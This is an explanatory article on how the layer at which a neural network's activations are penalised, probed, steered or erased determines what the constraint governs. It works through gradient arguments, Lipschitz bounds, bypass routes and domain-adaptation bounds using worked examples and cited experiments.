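# How the layer at which a neural network's representations are constrained determines what the constraint governs

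## Layers, probes, penalties and steering: the background

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its learned weights to combine the numbers it receives, then passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. Ordinary training scores only the final output. AI safety researchers also work directly with the activations between layers. They penalise changes in activations during training, use small classifiers to check activations for signs of deception, or edit activations to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They have to choose a layer, and how much of the network the intervention governs depends on that choice.

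Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model with 30 layers, which means she continues training the finished model on a smaller set of new examples. To preserve what the model computes at layer 10, she adds a penalty to the training loss that grows as the activations at that layer move away from their original values. Even if the penalty is close to zero when fine-tuning ends, layers 11 to 30 may have changed in almost any way that reduced the loss on the new examples, because the penalty provides no training signal to the layers after the one it measures.

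Experiments of this shape exist. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small six-layer models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In some runs they added this term to the loss:

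$$\lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the layer-5 activation on text $x$ under the current weights $\theta$, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is a saved copy of the weights, $N$ is the number of texts, and $\lambda$ (normally 2) sets the strength of the penalty. For one text whose activation moves from (1, 2) to (1, 4), the squared distance is 4, so the penalty is 8 when $\lambda = 2$. There is no such penalty on layer 6 or the output stage.

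Some models still learned the new task with the penalty holding the fifth of their six layers, but others learned very little. Across the 278 models, accuracy on new examples of the kind they had trained on ranged from 10% to 86% under the penalty, compared with a median of 89% without it. It is harder to say how much of the learning happened in layer 6, because Yang and Park refreshed the saved copy at intervals in these runs, which lets layer 5 change gradually, and their layer-by-layer measurements of weight change come from fine-tuning without the penalty.

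### From text to prediction

Those small models are transformers, as are the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. Every layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running vector is called the residual stream.

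A layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write layer $\ell$ as two additions, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The first part, attention, is the only one that moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights for only that position and earlier ones, then adds in a weighted mixture of what the residual stream holds at those positions. The second part, the feed-forward part or MLP, consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function between them and applies the same computation to each position separately.

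Each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector after layer 10 is the starting vector plus the attention and feed-forward outputs of the first ten layers. A later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an output matrix, $W_U$, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Only the prediction at the last position is used to continue the text. The model picks a token, appends it to the input and runs again.

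The most important consequence of these equations for constraining a layer is that the residual stream is the only channel between the parts of a transformer, across layers and positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a proposition. Whatever reaches layer 11 must therefore already be in the layer-10 vectors. It need not be in any particular vector, because attention in layer 11 can retrieve it from an earlier position.

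We can split the model into an encoder $g$ (layers 1 to $\ell$) and a predictor $f$ (all later layers). Given an input $x$, the encoder produces $z = g(x)$, the layer-$\ell$ vectors at all token positions, and the whole model outputs $f(g(x))$. In the opening case, $g$ has ten layers and $f$ has twenty.

The notation comes from work on a different problem. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, studied classifiers that have labels for one kind of data, say reviews of kitchen appliances, and must work on another, say reviews of books. The training method they analyse minimises

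$$R_S(f \circ g) + \alpha\, d\big(p_S^g(Z),\, p_T^g(Z)\big)$$

where $R_S$ is the error on the labelled data, $d$ measures how differently the encoder represents the two kinds of review, and $\alpha$ sets how much that difference counts. The predictor $f$ appears in the first term and is absent from the second. For a deep network, as Chuang and colleagues point out, somebody also has to decide where the encoder stops. The same 30 layers can be an encoder of ten and a predictor of twenty, or 25 and five.

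The constrained layer is the one whose activations enter the penalty. Layers closer to the input are upstream of it, and layers closer to the output are downstream. Downstream drift occurs when training changes what $f$ computes in a way that the penalty on $z$ does not measure.

### Reading, editing and replacing activations

A penalty acts during training, and afterward only its effect on the weights remains. The other common operations work on a trained model while it runs.

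The most common way to read a layer is with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from the layer's activations $h_\ell$. A linear probe computes $Wh_\ell + b$ and, for a categorical property, converts the result into probabilities. Yang and Park used a linear probe to test whether their models had formed a map of the world. The training text named cities by code numbers and never gave their coordinates. For each city, they took the layer-5 vectors at the last digit of the code and the comma after it, joined them into one vector of 256 numbers, and fitted a linear regression from that vector to the city's true coordinates. A good fit shows that the layer holds the information, but not that the model uses it.

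The logit lens needs no training. It skips the remaining layers and applies the model's own output matrix directly to an intermediate layer, computing $W_U h_\ell$ to produce a ranked list of tokens. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the layer-20 vector at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower gives a list with "France" first and "Paris" third. But $W_U$ fits the vectors of the last layer, and earlier layers may arrange the same information differently. The list can then look like noise even though the information is present.

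Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The standard example is refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that can make a chat model more or less likely to refuse requests. Barez and colleagues caution that such a direction may not be the only way the model represents refusal, and that structures in other layers may have the same effect.

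The effect of adding a vector depends on whether the later layers were trained with it. In a separate experiment, Yang and Park turned each city's true coordinates into a vector and added it at the city's last token, at the input of every layer after the first, throughout training. Accuracy on combinations of cities that fine-tuning had not covered rose from 17% to 90%, but it dropped to chance or below when they removed the vectors at test time, because the models had learned to depend on them. In ordinary steering, the weights are fixed before the vector is added, so the later layers receive a sum that did not occur in training.

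Erasure takes something out. Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no property has found the direction $w$. The simplest edit removes the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

With $h = (3, 4)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$. That probe now gives the same answer for every input. A second probe may still succeed along another direction, so Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020 to fit a probe, project out its direction, and repeat. The goal is linear erasure, which means that no linear classifier can predict the property from the edited activations better than a constant guess. This definition covers only linear classifiers at the edited layer. The part of $f$ after the edit is nonlinear and may still be able to extract the property.

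Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define the method as overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the output. For example, Lincroft and colleagues save a model's activations on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model predicts "Rome". They then rerun the Colosseum prompt, replacing the layer-20 vector at the corresponding position with the one saved from "Tower", and the model predicts "Paris". Replacing one vector at one position was enough to change the answer. If the output had stayed at "Rome", the information that determined the answer would have been at another position or layer.

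Penalties, steering and erasure are all representation constraints because they act on a model's internal activations rather than its output. They differ in how the downstream layers can respond. When a penalty is applied during training, each step can change those layers' weights in whatever direction lowers the rest of the loss. The weights stay fixed when a finished model is edited, so any response comes from computations already in place.

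### Loss layer, trainable layers and token positions

"The researchers constrained layer 7" is an incomplete description of an experiment. It gives the layer at which they computed the loss, but not which weights they allowed to change or which token positions the loss covered.

In unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, the layer at which the loss is computed often differs from the set of layers whose weights are updated. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a method that pushes the activations on hazardous texts towards a shifted target and holds the activations on harmless texts near those of the original model. Both parts of the loss use a single layer $\ell$, and training updates only the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, because this was sufficient and saved memory on large models. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*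 (2025) uses the same arrangement, with a loss at layer 7 and updates to layers 5, 6 and 7. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer and the set of trainable layers independently.

Two experiments can both be described as constraining layer 10 but differ in whether the later layers can change. If the developer computes her loss at layer 10 and freezes the weights from layer 11 onward, the later layers receive different inputs but apply the same function $f$ to them. If she computes the same loss at layer 10 but trains all 30 layers on new examples, every weight can move, as in the model at the start, and $f$ can change.

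A loss at layer 10 would do nothing if only layers 11 to 20 were trainable, because changing the weights in those layers doesn't affect the loss.

The token positions a constraint covers can matter as much as the layers, though they get less attention. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to process a prompt with a misleading addition, such as a user's remark that he prefers a certain wrong answer, as if the addition were absent. Their loss is the squared distance between the residual streams on the two versions of the prompt, averaged over all layers. Training on all token positions led to divergent behaviour, so they restricted the loss to the longest matching run of tokens at the end of both versions. This run excludes the misleading addition and the model's answer. While the model writes its answer, attention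 can still draw on the vectors at tokens the loss doesn't cover.

Such a path is a bypass route, which carries information to the output without passing through the constrained activations. *Language-Switching Triggers* observes that the last token of the prompt is the only position with access to the entire input. This makes it an attractive place for a constraint or a probe, but the architecture doesn't guarantee that its activation contains everything later layers use. If a penalty constrains only the last token's vector at layer 10, attention in layer 11 can still read information missing from that vector at every earlier position. A penalty must cover all positions to constrain the whole of $z$, the input on which $f$ depends.

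## What a constraint at one layer fixes and what it leaves free

The reason to expect trouble after a constrained layer is an argument in three steps. For a penalty on the activations at layer $\ell$:

1. The penalty has zero gradient with respect to every weight after layer $\ell$.
2. Those weights therefore change only in response to the other losses.
3. Weights that are free to move during training do move.

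The first step follows from calculus, except in networks that reuse weights. The second step is slightly wrong, and the error matters. Only experiments can support the third step.

### Where the gradient goes

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights up to layer $\ell$ and $\phi$ for all the later ones, including the output matrix. Fine-tuning on a new task with a penalty at layer $\ell$ minimises

$$L(\theta,\phi) = L_{\text{new}}\big(f_\phi(g_\theta(x))\big) + \lambda\,\lVert g_\theta(x) - z_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

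where $z_{\text{ref}}$ holds the activations of the original model on the same text. Gradient descent moves each weight against the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. Since $\phi$ does not appear in the penalty,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial \phi}$$

For given values of the weights, making $\lambda$ a thousand times larger would leave this derivative exactly as it was.

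Constraining an intermediate layer leaves the later layers free to change, which is an advantage if the aim is to learn a new task but a problem for a developer who is counting on the constraint to preserve the old behaviour. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, fine-tuned BERT-large, a 24-layer model, with a penalty that kept the activations at layer 5, 10 or 20 near their original values. They wanted to stop fine-tuning from degrading the model's general-purpose representations, and they suspected that the top layers were better left unconstrained. With 500 training examples per task, the average score over 13 language tasks was 77.2 with the penalty on an intermediate layer, 74.3 with it on the top layer, and 73.8 without it.

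The zero-gradient claim fails when later layers share weights with earlier ones. ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, uses the same weights in every layer, so a penalty on layer 5 also changes layer 6. Many language models, including GPT-2, use one matrix to look up token vectors at the input and to score tokens at the output. In those models, a penalty at any layer $\ell$ sends a gradient to the output matrix through the lookup table. That gradient helps keep the representations at layer $\ell$ in place but does nothing to preserve what the later layers compute.

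The second step needs more correction because most training runs also apply weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every update. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, write it as $W \mapsto (1-\lambda\eta)W$, where $\lambda$ is the decay strength and $\eta$ the learning rate. With a decay strength of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.00002, 15,000 updates shrink a weight by about 0.3%, so the effect is usually small in fine-tuning.

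Gradient clipping also links the layers. It scales down the whole gradient when its overall size passes a limit (Yang and Park set it at 1), so a large penalty gradient in the early layers can shorten the later layers' steps. Optimisers such as AdamW undo much of this because they scale each weight's step by the recent size of its own gradient.

The layers after the constrained one learn from the activations they receive. A penalty that holds those activations in place therefore changes what the later weights must do to fit the new task, even though the penalty has no gradient with respect to those weights.

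### An example with two weights

Take a network with a single weight on each side of the constrained layer:

$$y = v \cdot g \cdot x$$

The encoder multiplies the input by $g$ and the predictor multiplies the result by $v$. Both start at 1, so the network begins as $y = x$. The new task requires $y = 3x$. For the input $x = 1$, the task loss is $(vg-3)^2$.

Without a penalty, gradient descent brings both weights to $\sqrt 3 \approx 1.73$, because they start equal and enter the loss symmetrically. With the penalty $(g-1)^2$ on the encoder's activation, training ends at $g = 1$, $v = 3$, where the total loss is zero. The penalty is zero there, even though the network has tripled its output on every input. Multiplying the penalty by 1000 would not change this solution.

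In this example, the penalty shifted all of the change to the later weight, which moved from 1 to 3. Without the penalty, it would have moved only to 1.73.

Compare a penalty on the output, $9(vg-1)^2$. Writing $p$ for the product $vg$, training minimises

$$(p-3)^2 + 9(p-1)^2$$

and the minimum is at $p = (3+9)/10 = 1.2$. The output stays close to its old value because this penalty has a gradient with respect to both weights. The cost is that the network has hardly learned the new task. A single product cannot equal 1 for the old behaviour and 3 for the new. A large network can often behave in the old way on old inputs and in the new way on new ones, so the conflict is rarely this severe.

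The output penalty constrains only the product $gv$, so $g = 12$, $v = 0.1$ satisfies it as well as $g = v = 1.095$. Yang and Park have evidence that this freedom matters in practice. They took two models that generalised badly after fine-tuning and trained them to match the predictions of a model that generalised well. The predictions moved closer, and in one of the two models the divergence from the better model fell from 0.10 to 0.02. But accuracy on new combinations of cities after fine-tuning stayed at 0.07, about the level of chance. When Yang and Park matched the layer-5 activations instead, and kept that loss during fine-tuning, accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27.

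### What the constraint does hold

If the penalty stays at zero, the activations at layer $\ell$ do not change on the texts and positions it covers, so a probe trained on them keeps giving the same readings. The later layers receive only these activations, so two texts with identical activations at every position must produce the same output, however the later weights change.

This limit can make a new task hard to learn, and it probably explains part of the wide range of accuracies that Yang and Park found under their layer-5 penalty. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) found something similar in networks that learned a series of image tasks. Networks that rehearsed old examples kept their performance on the first task while its representation moved. Adding a penalty that anchored the old representation made them worse at learning later tasks.

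So old behaviour can survive without a fixed representation. For safety, the question that matters is whether behaviour can change while the representation is held fixed. Yang and Park also measured how much their models forgot of the original training tasks when fine-tuned under the layer-5 penalty. The penalty cut forgetting by about half in one of four models and made no difference in the other three. This fits the two-weight example, since the penalty did not cover layer 6 or the output matrix. However, Yang and Park did not trace the forgetting to those weights, and layer 5 itself may have changed somewhat.

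### Do the later layers move?

On a new task, the derivative $\partial L_{\text{new}}/\partial\phi$ is almost never zero at the start, so $\phi$ almost always moves. How much it moves, and where, has to be measured. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, compared networks before and after 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the models were transformers, but they included a recurrent network and a state-space model, which process text by updating a running state.

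Billa fed each model the same 290 texts before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each text at seven depths. At each depth this gives two tables of numbers, $X$ and $Y$, with one row per text. After centring both tables and scaling them to the same size, Billa computed the Procrustes distance

$$\Delta_P = \lVert X - YR^*\rVert_F$$

where $R^*$ is the rotation or reflection that brings $Y$ closest to $X$, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A distance of 0 means that the activations are the same up to a rotation. The maximum is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$, for activations that have essentially nothing in common.

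A straight line fitted to the seven distances rose towards the output in 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary optimiser settings. In 38 of those runs Billa had frozen the lower half of the layers, which all but forces the line to rise, so the more informative figure is 151 of the remaining 152. A rising line doesn't mean that the last layer moved most. When Billa trained Pythia-160m to tell sentences apart, the distance reached 1.18 at 40% of the depth and fell to 0.57 at the final layer.

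Billa measured the final layer's share of the change with another measure, one minus CKA, where CKA is a similarity score from 0 to 1 that also ignores rotation. On average, the final layer accounted for 37% of the total change over the seven depths in RoBERTa-base, 41% in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160m, 98% in GPT-2 medium and 100% in OPT-125m. The highest figures depend heavily on the choice of measure. In OPT's run on ordinary next-word prediction, the CKA measure shows no change before the final layer, but the Procrustes distances add up to 0.222 over the six earlier depths, compared with 0.278 at the final layer, which would put the final layer's share at 56%.

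Later layers might change more only because they are closer to the loss and receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that each layer's weights moved by 0.1% of their size. In BERT-base, OPT-125m and GPT-2, where attention feeds into the MLP, change still increased with depth in 10 of 12 runs. In Pythia and CodeGen, where attention and the MLP take the same vector as input in parallel, it clearly increased in only 2 of 8. This contrast did not hold in larger models. On next-word prediction with the same rescaling, Pythia's slope rose from zero at 160 million parameters to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, while OPT's fell from 0.296 at 125 million to 0.099 at 1.3 billion.

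The size of the updates therefore explains part of the pattern, and how much it explains varies by model and task. This matters to anyone asking whether later layers are naturally more specialised, but less to a developer with a constraint at layer 10, because ordinary training does not equalise the updates.

These distances are hard to use as evidence about the later weights because activations at layer 12 also reflect everything that changed in layers 1 to 11. The distance could grow with depth even if only the first layer had learned anything. The frozen runs help because, with the lower half of the layers fixed, most of what changes above them has to come from the upper half. The table shows four of these runs beside the corresponding runs with nothing frozen. The objectives are predicting masked words, judging whether one sentence follows another, and telling sentences apart.

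| Model and objective | Distance at 40% of depth, lower half frozen | Distance at final layer, lower half frozen | Distance at final layer, nothing frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, masked words | 0.090 | 0.323 | 0.330 |
| BERT-base, next sentence | 0.065 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| GPT-2 medium, telling sentences apart | 0.005 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| Pythia-160m, telling sentences apart | 0.028 | 0.394 | 0.571 |

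In the first three rows, the final layer moved about as far with the lower half frozen as it did when the whole network was trained. The distances in the frozen layers are small but not zero, possibly because the token embeddings beneath them could still change.

Billa's runs show that later layers move during fine-tuning, even when the layers beneath them are frozen. None of the runs included a representation penalty, so they are not evidence of drift under one, where training can allow a little movement at the constrained layer to get a better fit elsewhere.

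Whether the later layers alone can learn a new task depends on the task. Billa also unfroze BERT-base and the state-space model Mamba layer by layer from the output end, to find the fewest layers that brought the loss within 5% of full fine-tuning. BERT needed only its last layer to learn the next-sentence task, but its top six of 12 to learn to predict masked words. Both models needed every layer to learn to tell sentences apart. A penalty on BERT's layer 11 would barely slow a developer training the model on the next-sentence task, and would do little to protect whatever the last layer did before.

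### A penalty that moved the work elsewhere

A pretraining experiment shows training going around a penalty in the opposite direction. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, started from the observation that in many language models the middle layers barely turn the residual-stream vector, while the last layer turns it sharply. They measured the turn at layer $\ell$ as

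$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1 - \cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)}{2}$$

which is 0 when the vector keeps its direction and 0.5 when it turns by a right angle. They then trained Llama-type models from scratch with a penalty on these turns.

Penalising only the last layer moved the jump to the layer before it, even though the penalty had a gradient with respect to all the earlier layers. A large turn in the second-to-last layer satisfied the penalty, so the gradient didn't discourage one. A penalty can therefore have a nonzero gradient with respect to a layer without governing it, although a zero gradient does guarantee that the penalty doesn't govern the layer directly.

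Shibata and colleagues therefore penalised every layer, with the heaviest weights near the output. In their model with 3.4 billion parameters and 30 layers, the turn at the last layer fell from 0.0758 to 0.0018. Most of the first 26 layers turned the vector modestly more than in the ordinary model. Layer 14, for example, went from 0.0362 to 0.0397. Average benchmark accuracy rose from 60.2 to 60.8. The models reached the same goal but divided the work differently among their layers, and the penalty influenced that division without specifying it.

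### When a one-layer constraint governs the output

A penalty at one layer can fix the model's output completely if the activations match the originals exactly at every token position and the later weights stay frozen. Then $f$ is the same function and receives the same $z$, so it returns the same output. This guarantee covers only the texts on which the match holds, and a penalty measured on training texts does not guarantee a match on other texts.

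A model that meets all three conditions on a text also cannot learn to give a new answer to that text. To change some behaviour and preserve the rest, fine-tuning has to relax one of the conditions or apply the constraint only to texts where nothing should change.

Relaxing the freeze brings back the two-weight example. In general, let $f'$ be the later layers after training and $z'$ the new activations. The change in the output splits into two parts:

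$$f'(z') - f(z) = \big[f'(z') - f'(z)\big] + \big[f'(z) - f(z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the remaining mismatch at the constrained layer. The second is downstream drift, which can be large even when $z' = z$. For example, if $g$ goes from 1 to 1.1 and $v$ from 1 to 3, the output on $x = 1$ rises from 1 to 3.3. The mismatch accounts for 0.3 of this 2.3 increase, and drift accounts for the other 2.

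### How a small mismatch grows

In practice a penalty never reaches exactly zero. A Lipschitz bound limits how much difference the remaining mismatch can make. As Newhouse and colleagues define it, a function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $K$ if

$$\lVert f(z_1) - f(z_2)\rVert \le K\,\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert$$

for all inputs. When one function feeds into another, their bounds multiply. In a transformer, each attention or MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, so a block whose own output has a bound of 0.2 gives a combined bound of 1.2: the original error, plus at most a fifth of it again. Twelve such blocks can enlarge an error by a factor of up to $1.2^{12} \approx 8.9$. An error of 0.1 at the constrained layer may become 0.89.

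The exponent in this bound is the number of blocks after the constrained layer. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) builds the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer from two blocks per layer, attention and feed-forward. By that count, a 30-layer model has 40 blocks left after layer 10 and ten after layer 25. If each block contributes a factor of 1.2, the bound before the output matrix is about 1,470 for a constraint at layer 10 and 6.2 for one at layer 25.

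Standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz bound over all possible inputs, so Newhouse and colleagues had to modify it to train transformers with a guaranteed bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 from input to output predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

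The model's enormous bound is also very far from how the network behaved. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, that model's largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Multiplying worst cases assumes that every block stretches the error as much as it can, in the direction that the next block stretches most.

*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) found that errors of equal size at the edited layers grew 24.8 times by the final layer if they changed the vector's direction, and 7.8 times if they changed only its length. This is partly because transformers rescale vectors before most operations, which removes some errors in length. A typical penalty uses squared distance, which counts both kinds of error equally, so the same penalty value can correspond to quite different amounts of damage.

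The rate at which errors grow also varies with depth. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances of a single token through a language model and found that they grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank towards the end. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to that of the original disturbance. If the errors a penalty leaves behind behave the same way, halving them roughly halves their effect, and a constraint in the middle of the network avoids the steepest growth.

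Averaging errors or using a similarity measure that ignores rotation can hide a mismatch that matters. A penalty is usually averaged over texts, so if one text in a thousand has a squared error of 10 and the rest match perfectly, the average is only 0.01. Procrustes distance and CKA ignore rotation, which can change the output of a frozen later layer. If training turned every activation of (1, 0) into (0, 1), the Procrustes distance could be zero, but a later layer that uses the first coordinate would receive 0 instead of 1.

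*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that individual features in CLIP, a model that links images with text, could still change during fine-tuning even when a squared-distance penalty kept CKA similarity to the original representations at 1.0. Razdaibiedina and colleagues deliberately allow such changes in one version of their method, which requires only that a small network can reconstruct the old activations from the new ones.

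### Bypass routes

The condition about token positions can fail even if the later weights never change. Suppose the constrained layer holds two numbers, $a$ at the last token and $b$ at an earlier one, and that attention in the next layer computes

$$y = a + 0.5\,b$$

Suppose $y = a + 0.5b$, where $b$ comes from an earlier token and a penalty covers only $a$. At the start $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so $y = 1$. If training changes the encoder so that $b$ becomes 4, $y$ becomes 3, even though the penalty is still zero and the weight of 0.5 hasn't changed. The new information reaches the output through the earlier token.

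*Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs* (2024) measures how such influence spreads. The method shrinks one token's residual-stream vector at the input, by anything from a tiny fraction to almost all of it, and records the change at every other position after each attention and MLP block. The disturbance reaches later tokens through attention.

A penalty on the last token's vector also constrains the vectors at earlier tokens a little, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. A weight change that alters the last vector will often alter the earlier ones too, and the penalty resists that change. But the vectors differ between positions, so training may still arrive at weight changes that alter the earlier vectors with little effect on the last.

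Information can also bypass the penalty within a single position. If the penalty applies only to the output of the MLP in layer 10, information already in the residual stream bypasses that MLP through the residual connection. If it applies only to the direction that a probe reads, every other direction is unconstrained. Penalising the full residual-stream vector at every position closes these routes for the text that the penalty covers.

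Suppose a developer alters a model's encoder, uses a penalty to match all the original activations on a prompt exactly, and freezes the later layers. The model's prediction for the first token of its answer cannot change. Once the model appends that token, the altered encoder computes a vector at a new position, which the penalty never covered, so the answer may differ from the second token on.

### Drift, recovery and self-repair

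Researchers describe several different things as later layers "getting around" a constraint, and these need different remedies. To compare them using a single property, suppose that layer 10 of a model represents whether a prompt is in French.

Downstream drift happens during training. The representation of French at layer 10 stays the same, but the weights of layers 11 to 30 change so that the model does something different with it. One test is to put the original layers 11 to 30 back on top of the fine-tuned lower layers. If the old behaviour returns, the change was in the later weights.

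A network can recover erased information within a single forward pass, without any change to its weights. For example, an engineer might linearly erase the distinction between French and English at layer 10, yet a probe at layer 15 can tell them apart again. Attention may have copied the information from positions the engineer did not edit, or later layers may have converted a surviving nonlinear trace into a form that a linear probe can read. Several experiments measure how often erased information returns this way.

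Self-repair, in which later layers offset part of an edit's effect, also occurs in networks with fixed weights. For example, when a researcher deletes the output of an attention head in layer 10 that makes French words more likely, heads in later layers contribute more than before, and the prediction changes by less than the deleted contribution. Studies of steering have tested whether later layers undo an added vector in the same way.

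Recovery and self-repair can occur together, but either can also occur alone. A probe at layer 15 may detect that the prompt is French while the model still answers in English, so the information has returned without its effect on the output. The opposite can happen when later layers rescale their input, which may strengthen a weakened signal without restoring any information the edit removed.

Freezing layers 11 to 30 keeps their weights from drifting, but it does not protect against recovery or self-repair, because both depend on computations those layers already perform.

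## Placing a training constraint early or late in the network

In a 30-layer model, moving the constraint from layer 10 to layer 20 reduces the number of later layers that can drift from twenty to ten. It also increases the number of layers that training can use to satisfy the constraint from ten to twenty, and this more powerful encoder may satisfy it in a way the developer did not want.

The mathematics of this trade-off comes from domain adaptation. There, a classifier has labels for one kind of data, the source (say book reviews), but has to work on another, the target (say reviews of kitchen appliances). Domain-invariant training makes the representations of the two indistinguishable at a chosen layer, in the hope that later layers that classify the source correctly will also classify the target correctly.

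### A bound with a term for each side of the constraint

Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2019), in *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations*, derived an upper limit on the target error for every layer at which a developer could apply the constraint. It rests on a measure of disagreement between classifiers. Let $R_S(h,h')$ be the fraction of source examples on which classifiers $h$ and $h'$ give different answers, and $R_T(h,h')$ the same fraction for the target. For a set $\mathcal{H}$ of possible classifiers, the divergence between source and target is

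$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}} \lvert R_S(h,h') - R_T(h,h')\rvert$$

where sup stands for the largest value over all pairs. If two classifiers agree on every book review but disagree on 30% of the appliance reviews, the divergence is at least 0.3. The labelled book reviews cannot show which of the two is better, and their error rates on appliance reviews may be up to 30 percentage points apart.

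Now split a network $h$ after layer $i$ into an encoder $g_i$ and a predictor. Let $\mathcal{G}_i$ be all the functions that the first $i$ layers could compute with other weights, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ all the functions that the remaining layers could compute. Writing $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ for the network's error rates on the two kinds of data, the bound is

$$R_T(h) \le R_S(h) + D_i + C_i + \lambda_i$$

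The source error $R_S(h)$ is the only term that the developer can measure directly, because she has the labels.

The next term, the latent divergence $D_i$, applies the definition above to the activations at layer $i$. The encoder is fixed, and the search runs over pairs of predictors from $\mathcal{F}_i$. The term is large if two settings of the later layers could agree on the source activations but disagree on the target activations, so it measures how much freedom the constraint leaves the later layers. If the source and target activations have the same distribution, the term is zero however powerful the later layers are.

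The embedding complexity $C_i$ measures the freedom before the constraint:

$$C_i = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}_i;\; g,g'\in\mathcal{G}_i} \lvert R_S(fg,fg') - R_T(fg,fg')\rvert$$

Here the two classifiers share a predictor but have different encoders. The term is large if the first $i$ layers are flexible enough to allow two encoders that lead to the same answers on the source but different answers on the target.

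The last term is the smallest value of $2R_S(f'g_i) + R_S(f'g') + R_T(f'g')$ over all predictors $f'$ and encoders $g'$. It is small if some $f'$ and $g'$ together classify both source and target data well, and $f'$ also classifies source data well when attached to the trained encoder $g_i$.

Chuang and colleagues prove that as $i$ increases, the latent divergence never rises and the embedding complexity never falls. In an eight-layer network, for example, any two settings of layers 6 to 8 are also two settings of layers 4 to 8 in which layers 4 and 5 keep their present weights. The search for disagreeing predictors with a split after layer 3 therefore includes every pair available with a split after layer 5, so its maximum is at least as large. The later split allows more pairs of encoders, because encoders that end at layer 5 can also differ in layers 4 and 5, which encoders that end at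 layer 3 have to share.

The proof about the latent divergence compares two depths in one trained network, so it does not show how training with the penalty at layer 3 would differ from training with it at layer 5. It also does not identify the best layer, because the sum of a term that falls with depth and one that rises can be smallest at either end of the network or anywhere between, and the terms are hard to compute for a real network.

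### A perfect alignment with the classes swapped

A small example from the same work shows how an encoder can have too much freedom. The data are points in a plane that belong to two classes, and the source and target points occupy separate regions. The encoder maps each point to a single number. The class proportions differ slightly between source and target, with, say, 55% of the source points and 45% of the target points being positive.

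A linear encoder can at best project the plane onto a line so that target points land among source points of the same class. The classifier then makes no errors on the target, but a mismatch of 0.1 remains because 55% of the source and only 45% of the target fall on the positive side.

A nonlinear encoder can remove that mismatch by swapping the classes. It maps the target negatives onto the source positives, each 55% of their domain, and the target positives onto the source negatives, each 45%. The two distributions then match exactly and the classifier is still perfect on the source, so the training loss is lower than for the linear encoder, even though the classifier is wrong about every target example.

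No change in the later layers could help here without spoiling the source, because they receive the same activations for opposite classes.

### Error against depth

Chuang and colleagues used domain-adversarial training to measure the effect in real networks. They trained a small second network, the discriminator, to predict from the activations at the chosen layer whether an example came from the source or target domain, and they trained the encoder to make those predictions fail.

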